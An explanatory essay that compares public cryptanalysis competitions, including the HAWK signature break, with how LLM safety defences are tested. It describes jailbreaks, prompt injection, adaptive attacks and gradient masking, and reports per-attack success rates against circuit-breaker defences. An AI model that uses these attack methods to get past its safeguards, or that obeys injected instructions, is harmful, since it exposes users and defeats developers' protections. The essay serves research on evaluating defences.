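# Public cryptanalysis rounds as a model for testing LLM safety defences

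## LLM safety defences, ciphers and what it means to break them

In a public cryptanalysis round, anyone may attack a set of published cryptographic designs for a fixed period, after which the organisers drop the weak ones. Several of the standards that protect web traffic came out of such rounds. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, similarly need to test whether their safety defences hold against people who want to get past them. A safety defence is any training method, filter or prompt meant to stop a model from giving harmful output or obeying instructions that an outsider has planted in its input. How much of the cryptographers' practice developers could borrow depends on how closely a safety defence resembles a cipher, and the two have less in common than the shared terms "attack" and "break" suggest.

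### How a language model reads text

A language model computes with numbers, so software must first convert the text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Many tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts with a small base vocabulary of single symbols and repeatedly adds a new entry by joining two that often appear side by side. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) describes how the base vocabulary and the list of merges together give a fixed way to turn any string of text into a finite sequence of tokens. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone may download, has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

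The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) fixed during training. In GPT-2 Small, an older model that researchers still use for experiments, each vector has 768 numbers. GPT-2 Small adds a second vector of the same length to mark the token's position, and twelve layers refine the sum, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes. The vectors in gpt-oss have 2,880 numbers, so its embedding table holds 201,088 × 2,880 numbers, or about 579 million. A second table of the same size turns the last layer's output into a score for every possible next token. The model picks a token according to the scores, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

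An attacker who types into a chat window can only feed the model's layers vectors from the 201,088 rows of its embedding table, though that still allows about 10^106 sequences of twenty tokens. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can skip the tokenizer and feed the layers any list of 2,880 numbers, including lists that match no row and so correspond to no text.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injections

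A model first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and picks up abilities in the process that its developer would rather not offer to the public. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which answers are better, and part of this training teaches it to refuse some requests. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse requests for illicit advice, among other things. It also trained the model to prioritise conflicting instructions in a fixed order, with the system's first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and text returned by tools near the bottom. Refusal training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't reliably remove the knowledge behind them, so attackers can still try to recover it.

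A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safety defence was meant to prevent. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put this in symbols. Let M be the model and P a harmful request that M would normally refuse. The attacker rewrites P with a transformation T and receives the response R = M(T(P)). A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether R fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares R with the original request because T may have disguised it beyond recognition. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works across many harmful requests.

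Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user works against the model's developer, a prompt injection can let a third party work against the user. For example, a user might ask a model to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages to a stranger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), attributes the weakness to data and instructions reaching an LLM through the same channel. Databases have had a similar flaw for decades, which attackers exploit by typing commands into a field meant for a name.

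*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) groups defences against both by mechanism. Prompting defences add text to the model's input, such as by repeating the user's request after a passage from an untrusted source. Training defences change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. One of them, circuit breakers, pushes the model's internal representations of harmful content away from their usual directions. Filtering defences place a separate detector before or after the model and replace whatever the detector flags with a stock refusal. Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is unlikely to know. For example, a checking model may be told to repeat a hidden string after reading a suspicious text. If it fails to do so, the text has probably diverted it from its task.

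Xu and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act, and so identify one more family, which steers the model's choice of tokens as it generates text. They catalogue 34 attacks and 20 defences, seven of which retrain the model. They attribute the imbalance to the nature of the work, since a defender has to anticipate every way through and an attacker needs only one. The same is true of locks and ciphers, and cryptographers have dealt with it for longer.

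### Ciphers, keys and breaks

A cipher is a pair of algorithms, one that turns a readable message into ciphertext and one that turns it back. Both need a key, a short string of bits that the sender and recipient keep secret. If the cipher is sound, an eavesdropper without the key can do no better than try every possible key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. A signature scheme protects authorship rather than secrecy. The owner of a private key uses it to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. An attacker tries to forge a signature on a message that the owner never signed.

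A cryptographic scheme offers n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations, and its designers state in advance how many bits they claim. Cryptographers call the scheme broken once somebody finds an attack that takes fewer operations than the claim implies, even if the attack is impractical. An attack that recovered a 128-bit key in 2^120 operations would break the cipher in this technical sense, but it would not endanger anyone's messages, because no one can perform that many operations.

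Some breaks become practical. SHA-1 is a hash function, an algorithm that reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint. Based on the fingerprint's length, finding two files with the same fingerprint should have taken about 2^80 operations. By 2020, researchers had produced such a pair in two months on 900 graphics cards, at a cost of roughly $75,000.

For many ciphers, the claimed security level equals the key length, which acts as a security parameter, so a designer who wants more strength can specify a longer key. Attacks on public-key schemes, including signatures, are usually faster than trying every key. Cryptographers therefore estimate the strength of these schemes from the best known attack and revise the estimate when a better one appears. For this reason, a 3,072-bit key for RSA, a widely used public-key system, counts as only about 128 bits of security. Anyone can still state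 what an attack on these schemes must achieve and what resources it needs.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the defence

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The one that lasted is that a system must not depend on its own secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. In other words, designers should assume that the attacker knows everything but the key. The reason is that correspondents can replace a leaked key in moments, while an army whose secret algorithm leaks has to replace every device that uses it.

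*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to testing defences in machine learning. The guide was written mainly for image classifiers. Researchers had found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it, and many proposed defences had failed soon after publication. The guide asks researchers who propose a defence to state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It treats the whole defence as public.

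It allows exceptions for secrets that work like keys, meaning that the defender can replace them easily and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for every input qualify. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Secret-knowledge defences for LLMs should be judged by the same criteria. A random string that changes with each check seems to meet them, but a hidden prompt whose wording is in the published code does not.

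Carlini and colleagues explain why a model should be tested by attackers rather than on a large random sample. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An adversary will search specifically for the input that causes it.

The guide is harder to apply to LLMs. In the image work, a typical rule let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and an attack succeeded if it produced a wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that studies of LLMs almost never limit the input this way, since any text might draw out a harmful answer, and that whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of opinion. This makes two of the guide's three ingredients, the attacker's goal and capabilities, harder to specify,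 but the advice about the attacker's knowledge still applies unchanged.

### Access, adaptive attacks and success rates

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can observe its internal states and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would raise or lower the chance of a chosen output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, according to whether the attacker sees the model's scores for possible next tokens or just the finished text. NIST uses the term gray-box for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

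A developer who publishes a model's weights gives everyone white-box access and cannot revoke it. Attacks found on an open model sometimes work on closed models too. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests because a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but not vice versa.

An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues regard tests without such attacks as nearly worthless, and they give gradient masking as an example. Some defences for image classifiers distorted the gradients that standard attacks follow, so those attacks failed and the defences looked secure, even though the harmful inputs still existed. Attackers who knew about the distortion recovered usable gradients by querying the model or by optimising a different quantity, and broke the defences.

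The usual score in such tests is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, under a stated budget and judge. Some researchers count individual attempts instead of requests, which can give a very different figure. An attack that works on 1% of independent attempts has an ASR of 1% when counted by attempt, but with 100 attempts per request it will get a harmful answer to about 63% of requests. Counting by request better reflects the risk a defender faces, since an attacker usually wants only one harmful answer.

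Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate, much like a survival rate in a clinical trial. If one drug's two-year survival rate is higher than another's three-year rate, that doesn't show the first drug is better. Similarly, ASRs of 0.65 and 0.40 don't show that the first jailbreak is more effective if the researchers used different requests, allowed different numbers of attempts or judged success by different criteria.

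A low attack success rate (ASR) can also come from refusing too much. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. Even so, 20 of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues examined measured attacks by success rate alone.

### Who does the testing

NIST contrasts machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under certain conditions. No such proofs exist for widely used AI algorithms, so developers adopt a defence because it seems to work. The contrast is fair, but it slightly overstates how much cryptography relies on proof. Nobody has proved that AES, the most widely used cipher, is secure. People trust it because skilled outsiders with every incentive to break it have tried for decades and failed.

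Safety defences seldom face that kind of opposition before publication. The people who build a defence are usually the first to test it, and they choose the attacks. Nasr and colleagues find that they tend either to reuse fixed collections of prompts that fooled earlier models or to run a general-purpose attack algorithm on a small computing budget without adapting it to the defence. This need not involve bad faith. Someone who has spent months building a defence is poorly placed to break it, and Carlini and colleagues devote a passage of their guide to urging authors to switch from defending to attacking.

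For years, defences have often proved weaker than first reported. The 2019 guide reported that most papers proposing defences were "quickly shown to be incorrect", and in 2025 NIST said that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries an attack their designers had not foreseen. Rando and colleagues found it unsurprising that the original evaluations of some LLM defences had overestimated their robustness. Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on twelve published LLM defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

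## How NIST competitions test a cryptographic scheme

Since the 1970s, NIST and its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, have chosen several important algorithms through competitions, most of them organised as a series of public cryptanalysis rounds. *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) surveys seven competitions, including five run by NIST or its predecessor. Daniel Bernstein is a cryptographer who has entered some of them and organised another, so he knows the procedure first-hand but is not a neutral observer. He found surprisingly little research on whether competitions reduce the risk of choosing a weak algorithm.

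### From draft criteria to a standard

The largest of the seven began because a big enough quantum computer, if built, would break RSA and most other public-key systems in use today. NIST wanted to replace them with new signature schemes and key-encapsulation mechanisms (KEMs). A KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open connection. According to NIST's own timeline in *Update on the NIST standardization of Additional Signature Schemes* (Regenscheid, 2023), the agency built up a project team and held a first conference between 2010 and 2015. It settled its criteria in 2016, after publishing a draft and asking for comments.

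NIST publishes its criteria in advance, so attackers know what they have to achieve. For signatures, it asked for schemes that resist forgery under an adaptive chosen-message attack, a requirement that one cryptographer quotes in the forum thread under NIST's *Announcement of the Onramp Round 2 Candidates* (2024). The attacker may ask the key's owner to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures, and wins by producing a valid signature on any other message, even a meaningless one. Few real attackers have this much freedom, but assuming it makes sense for the same reason that white-box testing does.

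NIST announced the post-quantum competition 20 months before submissions were due. It received 82 submissions and admitted 69 to the first round. Each included a specification, working code and a claimed security level. The designs were public from then on. Researchers posted attacks to a NIST mailing list, presented them at NIST's conferences or published them as papers, and the submitters responded in the same places.

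After 13 months NIST cut the field to 26, and in 2020 it cut it again to seven finalists and eight alternates. Teams that survive a cut can usually submit updated specifications and code, which NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* calls "tweaks". A tweak lets a team repair a flaw without starting again, but it also gives attackers a partly new target.

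In 2022 NIST selected four schemes and kept four others under study for a fourth round. For each winner, NIST drafts a standard, takes public comments on it and publishes a final version. Two of the 2022 winners, Kyber and Dilithium, became the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST selected another key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM), HQC, from the fourth round. In *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection*, it planned to publish the final standard about two years after that decision.

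Bernstein gives the size of the field at each stage. The months in this table count from the submission deadline.

| Competition | Organiser | Sought | Designs remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES (1998–2000) | NIST | Block cipher | 15 → 5 (month 14) → 1 (month 28) |
| eSTREAM (2005–2008) | ECRYPT, a European research network | Stream ciphers | 34 → 27 (month 11) → 16 (month 24) → 8 (month 36) |
| SHA-3 (2008–2012) | NIST | Hash function | 51 → 14 (month 9) → 5 (month 26) → 1 (month 48) |
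| CAESAR (2014–2019) | Committee of cryptographers | Ciphers that also detect tampering | 56 → 29 (month 16) → 15 (month 29) → 7 (month 48) → 6 (month 59) |
| Post-quantum (from 2017) | NIST | KEMs and signatures | 69 → 26 (month 13) → 15 (month 31) → 4 selected, 4 retained (month 55) |
| Lightweight (2019–2023) | NIST | Ciphers for small devices | 56 → 32 (month 6) → 10 (month 25) → 1 (month 48) |

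The newer contests lasted longer than the AES contest but had far more entries. Before the first cut, AES attackers had 14 months to examine 15 designs, or almost a month each, while SHA-3 attackers had nine months for 51, or about five days each. The early rounds therefore remove designs with flaws that specialists can spot quickly, and the few that remain receive most of the deeper analysis.

### What attackers found and what they missed

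Within a year, cryptanalysts had publicly broken 5 of the 15 AES entries. Most attacks on the stronger entries were partial. AES, like most ciphers, scrambles its input by repeating an operation, called a round. Its 128-bit version has 10 rounds, and cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin it has. During the competition, one cryptanalyst proposed a minimum of 8 rounds for Rijndael, the cipher that became AES, and 17 for its rival Serpent, which had 32.

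Researchers still measure AES this way. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on seven-round AES that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's language models, found the improvement. The attack still needs the encryptions of about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, so it isn't a practical threat, but cryptographers learn slightly more from it about how far the full cipher is from being broken.

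SIKE, a KEM built on maps between elliptic curves, failed much later. Its method dated from 2011. Cloudflare and Google had tried SIKE in a large experiment, and it had been advertised as "a decade unscathed". In 2022, after three rounds, NIST kept it for a fourth and praised its small keys and ciphertexts. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered keys on an ordinary computer, and other researchers found one independently. A few experts had given warnings, but nobody had turned them into an attack.

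Reported times for the attack on SIKE differ by a factor of hundreds. Anthropic gives an hour on a laptop, which matches the first published code running against the smallest parameter set. Bernstein's figure of 11 seconds comes from later, much faster code running against the largest set, which its designers meant to offer 256 bits of security. Larger parameters would not have made SIKE secure, because the attack's running time grows only slowly as they increase.

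A design can win a competition and still be insecure. The eSTREAM committee chose the cipher F-FCSR as one of its eight winners, and researchers then showed how to break it using 13 megabytes of its output. The committee removed it five months after announcing the winners.

The AES competition tested the cipher thoroughly as a mathematical function but missed a different kind of weakness, in the software that runs it. Fast AES software looks up values in tables at positions that depend on the key. How long a lookup takes can depend on which entries the processor has used recently, so an attacker who measures the timing can work out the key. The attack works for any number of rounds, so the cipher's security margin doesn't protect against it. Rijndael's designers and NIST had both stated that these lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks.

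### HAWK

A more recent example is HAWK, a scheme submitted to NIST's separate 2022 call for additional signature schemes. Its designers, who included Léo Ducas of Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, offered compact keys and fast signing. HAWK was among the 14 candidates that passed the first round in October 2024. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, dated 14 May 2026, announced that it had advanced again after 18 months of further evaluation. The third round was due to last about two years.

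HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The grid it starts from is public. The private key is a matrix B that describes the grid by a set of short vectors. The public key is Q = B*B, where B* is the conjugate transpose of B. Q gives the lengths of those vectors and the angles between them, but not their directions. Anyone who finds a matrix B′ with B′*B′ = Q can forge signatures.

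The standard way to look for one is lattice reduction, which repeatedly searches for short vectors in blocks of a smaller dimension, β. By a common rule of thumb, each search takes 2^(0.292β) operations. The designers calculated that attacking HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, would require β = 452, which gives about 2^132 operations.

Other researchers had already worked out most of a faster attack. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that an attacker who knew a nontrivial automorphism of the lattice, a hidden symmetry that maps the lattice onto itself, could reduce the problem to a lattice of at most half the dimension. That would halve the number of security bits. Pulles presented the result at NIST's conference in September 2025. The result did not yet threaten HAWK, because nobody knew how to find such a symmetry efficiently from the public key.

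Mythos Preview found a way. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give the argument, which runs as follows:

1. The entries of B are combinations of powers of a number ζ, some power of which equals 1. Replacing ζ with −ζ throughout turns B into another matrix, τ(B).
2. Let V = B⁻¹τ(B). An attacker cannot compute V directly without B. However, V satisfies two sets of linear equations whose coefficients all come from the public key.
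3. The solutions to those equations form a new lattice with n dimensions, where the original had 2n, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
4. The new lattice has an almost cubic shape, so an attacker can find V by searching in blocks of dimension n/2 + 1. For HAWK-512, where n = 512, this means 257 instead of 452.
5. V supplies the missing symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles's method then yields a working private key.

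Straznickas and Weis know of no earlier reduction of this kind that used any symmetry of the number system other than complex conjugation. In its report on the second round, NIST had encouraged more analysis of this problem, but noted that existing techniques did not seem to apply to the number systems HAWK uses.

| Version | Purpose | Block dimension | Estimated cost of recovering a key |
|---|---|---|---|
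| HAWK-256 | Practice target for cryptanalysts | 211 → 129 | 2^64 → 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | NIST's lowest security level | 452 → 257 | 2^150 → 2^108 gates |
| HAWK-1024 | NIST's highest security level | 940 → 513 | 2^288 → 2^182 gates |

The first row is on a different scale from the other two. It uses the rule of thumb, which the paper applies to get a starting complexity of 2^62, slightly below the 2^64 in Anthropic's announcement. The other rows estimate the number of elementary logic operations, or gates, in the whole attack. A single search against HAWK-256 takes about 2^52 gates. So even for a well-defined mathematical task, an estimate in bits means little without its unit.

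According to Anthropic, finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialise in lattices, and mostly advised on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one made the central idea work although another rejected it as infeasible. The finished program recovers a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026), then checks the key by signing a message with it.

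Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its findings in June, then published them and posted to NIST's public forum on 28 July. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next day. That speed is a little misleading, since the team had already had at least four weeks to check the mathematics in private. The Hacker News took its gate counts for the two larger versions of HAWK from the forum post.

Nobody can perform 2^108 operations, so HAWK-512 was still safe from any practical attack. But the HAWK team had claimed that it met NIST's lowest security level, which requires a scheme to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, or about 2^143 gates by NIST's estimate. HAWK-1024 would still have met that level, but its keys and signatures together are about as large as those of the smallest version of ML-DSA, according to a participant in the forum thread whose observation was reported by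 the security vendor Qtonic Quantum (2026). The HAWK team concluded that doubling the parameters, or moving to a more complex kind of lattice, would make HAWK uncompetitive with schemes that NIST had already standardised.

The evidence suggests that the process worked, because the flaw came to light before anyone deployed HAWK, although two rounds of expert scrutiny had missed it. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Daan van Gent judged that only one modest step had been missing, and Ducas recalled three or four earlier attacks that came very close. Ducas added that a human reached similar results later the same week. Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026), in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, a preprint received on 30 July, lowered the dimension by another route, to 385 for HAWK-512. Human researchers would quite likely have completed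 the attack during the third round. But if NIST had chosen its winners in May, HAWK could have become a standard with the flaw still in it.

### Bernstein's criticisms of competitions

Bernstein thinks that competitions are probably better than the alternatives but that they give cryptographers too much confidence. Part of the problem is that few people can analyse a new cipher at a high level and are willing to do it in public, and a competition gives them dozens of designs that might otherwise never have existed. It's therefore unclear whether each design gets more attention than it would outside a contest. After the AES field narrowed to five, attackers had nine months before final comments were due. A group of European cryptographers called the effort spent on the finalists "very limited" and compared it with the 17 person-years that IBM had put into DES, the US encryption standard of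 the 1970s.

Bernstein also argues that contests reward speed at the expense of security margins. Weaker versions of a scheme are usually faster, so a contest judged only on speed would favour the weakest design that nobody had yet broken. Organisers respond by setting a minimum security level, but designers then have a reason to stay close to it. NIST wrote that Serpent appeared to offer a high security margin and Rijndael an adequate one, and it chose Rijndael. Its only complaints about Serpent concerned performance. Bernstein says he had this in mind when he submitted his own cipher, Salsa20, with no more than 20 rounds. The eSTREAM committee selected a version with 12 rounds, but he still recommends 20.

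Ducas's account of HAWK supports Bernstein on this point. The team knowingly took a risk to maximize efficiency, and Ducas told Leiden University that they "went one step too far". But a cipher that is too slow may go unused. From 2015 Android required phones to encrypt their storage but exempted those on which AES ran too slowly, and these phones had no faster cipher until 2019. Bernstein accepts this argument in principle but complains that cryptographers often exaggerate how much speed users need.

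Bernstein attributes the exaggeration to the fact that academic cryptographers are paid to publish. A new design, an attack on it and a replacement all lead to papers, while the designers seldom suffer when a design fails. If a competition required twice as many rounds as each cipher seemed to need, most breaks would disappear, along with many papers. Bernstein supports this part of his case more with reasoning about incentives than with data. The same incentives also attract attackers to a contest, since breaking a leading candidate is one of the more prestigious results a cryptanalyst can publish.

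Some participants may want a weak algorithm to win. The first of the seven competitions produced DES, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) denied for years that it had tampered with the design. According to an internal NSA history, parts of which became public in 2008 and 2013, the agency worked with IBM before the final design was submitted to strengthen DES against every attack except trying all the keys, but it also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56 bits, which was short enough for attackers with enough hardware to try every key.

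Excluding a spy agency would not solve this, because the agency could hire consultants who don't disclose who they work for. When Bernstein organised CAESAR, he required every team to explain its design choices, analyse how someone could have hidden a weakness in the cipher, and declare that it had not hidden one. A saboteur can sign a false declaration, but may find it harder to invent a convincing reason for an odd design choice. CAESAR's committee also had to base its decisions on published analyses, and teams that lobbied its members in private risked disqualification.

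### What a competition adds to peer review

HAWK had already passed peer review at the ASIACRYPT conference in 2022. Conference referees have weeks to decide whether a paper is sound and interesting enough to publish, and they don't usually try to break what it proposes. A competition gives attackers a fixed specification, working code, a stated level of security and years to work on them. It also gives them a motive, because a rival team gains if a competing design is broken, and anyone can gain a reputation by breaking a likely standard.

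Partial attacks are also useful in a competition, because they help organisers choose between candidates and show other attackers where to look. Journal editors might have little interest in an attack on seven rounds of a ten-round cipher, or in one that works only if the attacker already has a symmetry that nobody can find. An attack published in 2024 undermined the mathematical assumption on which HAWK first rested, and the designers amended the assumption. Van Gent and Pulles published their attack in 2025, and Mythos Preview supplied the last step in 2026. Because HAWK has a small version, HAWK-256, Anthropic could demonstrate the complete attack on it, and others could check the attack without having to trust an estimate.

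In a NIST competition, a candidate that falls short of its claimed security must be revised or dropped. Peer review, by contrast, ends at publication, and a paper whose claims later fail usually stays in the literature. No organiser was responsible for withdrawing the LLM defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Scrutiny of NIST's schemes continues after selection. In December 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026), Claude discovered a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattice that both standards use, although the standards remain secure against it.

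It is hard to tell whether competitions produce safer algorithms, since nobody has run the same selection with and without one. Bernstein can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without a competition. One is Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST standardised by its ordinary process. After investigating how that happened, an advisory committee urged NIST in 2014 to use open competitions where appropriate. No problems with the six ciphers selected in the CAESAR competition became public in the following 59 months, though Bernstein adds that this doesn't guarantee anyone has found the best attacks.

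## Writing a robustness claim that an attack can refute

HAWK's designers had stated how much work an attack should take, so cryptographers could show that it had fallen short. Carlini and colleagues want the same from people who build machine learning defences. Without a threat model, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. The defence's designers can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and a critic can declare the defence broken after using an attack that no defence could withstand.

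### What a cryptographic submission contains

NIST's *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation* lists six things that teams entering its post-quantum competition had to submit: a specification, a performance analysis, test values, the expected security strength, an analysis of known attacks, and a statement of advantages and limitations. The specification had to contain every equation and table needed to implement the scheme, with reasons for the main design decisions. The test values pair inputs with their correct outputs, so anyone who writes their own version of the scheme can check that they are attacking the function the designers submitted.

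For each known attack, the team had to estimate the cost. NIST also encouraged teams to specify deliberately weak versions, such as HAWK-256.

The call for submissions to CAESAR (2014), the competition that Bernstein organised, asked for reference code written for clarity, since faster versions could come later. It also asked for a table of security goals in bits, with separate entries for keeping a message secret and for detecting changes to it. An attack that let someone alter messages undetected would therefore refute the second entry but not the first.

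CAESAR's rule on design rationale, which required designers to declare that they had hidden no weaknesses, was stricter than NIST's. To help rule out sabotage, NIST asked only for the origin of any constants or tables, because a designer who can choose a constant can search for one that weakens the scheme. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022), in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, think somebody almost certainly did this with the random-number generator Dual EC DRBG.

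For LLM defences, tuning to a test is a bigger worry than sabotage. A team that adjusts its defence until it passes a particular test will score well on that test but perhaps not on others, so its design rationale should state which attacks and requests it used during development.

### What the security claim fixes

A cryptographic security claim specifies what the attacker can do and what counts as a break. In NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, a forger may see signatures on up to 2^64 chosen messages, and an attacker on an encryption scheme may have up to 2^64 chosen ciphertexts decrypted. To break the encryption scheme, the attacker only has to tell which of two known messages was encrypted.

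NIST couldn't predict how fast quantum computers would become, so it defined the required work by comparison with existing standards, in five categories. These range from the work of finding a 128-bit AES key, the level HAWK-512 missed, to that of finding a 256-bit AES key, which NIST estimates at 2^272 classical gates.

The claim also needs a limit on the probability of success, since an attacker who guesses a 128-bit key at random has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right. Judson and Feigenbaum give a standard example, the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which underlies some public-key schemes. The attacker, an algorithm A, receives a public element g of a suitable number system, along with g^x and g^y, where x and y are secret random numbers. A also receives either g^xy or an unrelated element g^z, and tries to tell which. Leaving out the public values, the assumption is that

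|Pr[A(g^x, g^y, g^z) = 1] − Pr[A(g^x, g^y, g^xy) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

for every algorithm A whose running time is at most a polynomial function of n, the security parameter. The left side measures how differently A behaves in the two cases. The right side is a quantity that eventually falls below the inverse of every polynomial in n, as 2^−n does and 1/n^10 does not. One line thus fixes the attacker's access, goal, work and chance of success, and anyone who finds an algorithm that violates it has refuted the assumption.

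### How circuit breakers work

Circuit breakers are a good test of whether an LLM defence could support a robustness claim that an attack can refute, because their designers released code and reported results for ten kinds of test. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that refusal training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place. Its method, representation rerouting, disrupts the model's internal states while the model produces harmful text. The designers expected it to work against unforeseen attacks, reasoning that a model must represent harmful content in order to write it, however the attacker elicits it.

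A representation here is the vector that a layer of the model produces for a token. Training compares the representations in two copies of the model, one frozen and one updated through adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the original ones.

The training data come in two sets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a model that had no safety training. For models that already refuse well, they removed some of the requests and kept the answers, because the requests would put the model in a refusing state, with nothing harmful to disrupt. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous, plus, for one of the models, examples of correct refusals.

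Let r be the frozen copy's representation of a piece of text and r′ the changing copy's. On harmful text, training reduces the rerouting loss:

L_s = max(0, cos(r, r′)), where cos(r, r′) = r·r′ / (‖r‖ ‖r′‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If r is (1, 0) and r′ is (0.6, 0.8), the loss is 0.6. When r′ reaches (0, 1), the loss is zero, and turning r′ further does not lower it because the formula keeps only the positive part of the cosine. On text from the retain set, training reduces the distance between the two vectors, L_r = ‖r − r′‖, so that the model keeps treating harmless text as before.

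The total loss is c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r, and the two weights change during training. At step t of T,

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

For Meta's Llama 3, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150, so the rerouting weight falls from about 10 to 5 while the retain weight rises from almost 0 to 5. Training first breaks the harmful representations and then gives more weight to preserving the rest. They applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and training took 20 minutes on one graphics card.

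The defence had the intended effect inside the model. When Zou and colleagues supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, the representations began to diverge from the original ones at layer 10, before the model had generated a word of its own. This result can't establish that every route to harmful text passes through representations like those in the training data. Zou and colleagues also trained versions on single categories of harm and found that protection depended largely on how close the test category was to the training category.

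### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral 7B, on requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and attacks. They scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier and checked the results by hand. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, before and after adding circuit breakers.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
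|---|---|---|---|
| None | Makes the request directly | 57.8 → 4.9 | 12.4 → 1.2 |
| Manual | Uses jailbreaks that people wrote | 77.4 → 6.8 | 8.3 → 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | Generates natural-looking jailbreaks by computer | 93.4 → 0.0 | 3.7 → 0.0 |
| TAP-T | Reuses jailbreaks found against another model | 85.8 → 17.5 | 17.4 → 2.1 |
| PAIR | Has a second model revise the prompt repeatedly | 69.5 → 23.3 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
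| GCG | Uses gradients to choose tokens to add | 88.7 → 11.2 | 44.5 → 2.5 |
| Multilingual | Translates the request into six languages | 34.1 → 7.3 | 19.3 → 3.5 |
| Prefilling | Writes the start of the model's answer | 95.0 → 4.9 | 84.9 → 3.3 |
| Input embedding | Optimises the vectors fed to the model | 92.1 → 15.7 | 80.4 → 9.6 |
| RepE | Alters the model's internal states | 73.7 → 6.2 | 91.2 → 8.7 |
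| Average | | 76.7 → 9.8 | 38.1 → 3.8 |

The rates fell by 87% on average for Mistral and 90% for Llama. The team also tested a version of Mistral that other researchers had trained specifically to resist GCG. GCG succeeded against it 7.8% of the time, less often than against circuit breakers, but TAP-T succeeded 68.7% of the time. Circuit breakers, the broader approach, therefore generalised better.

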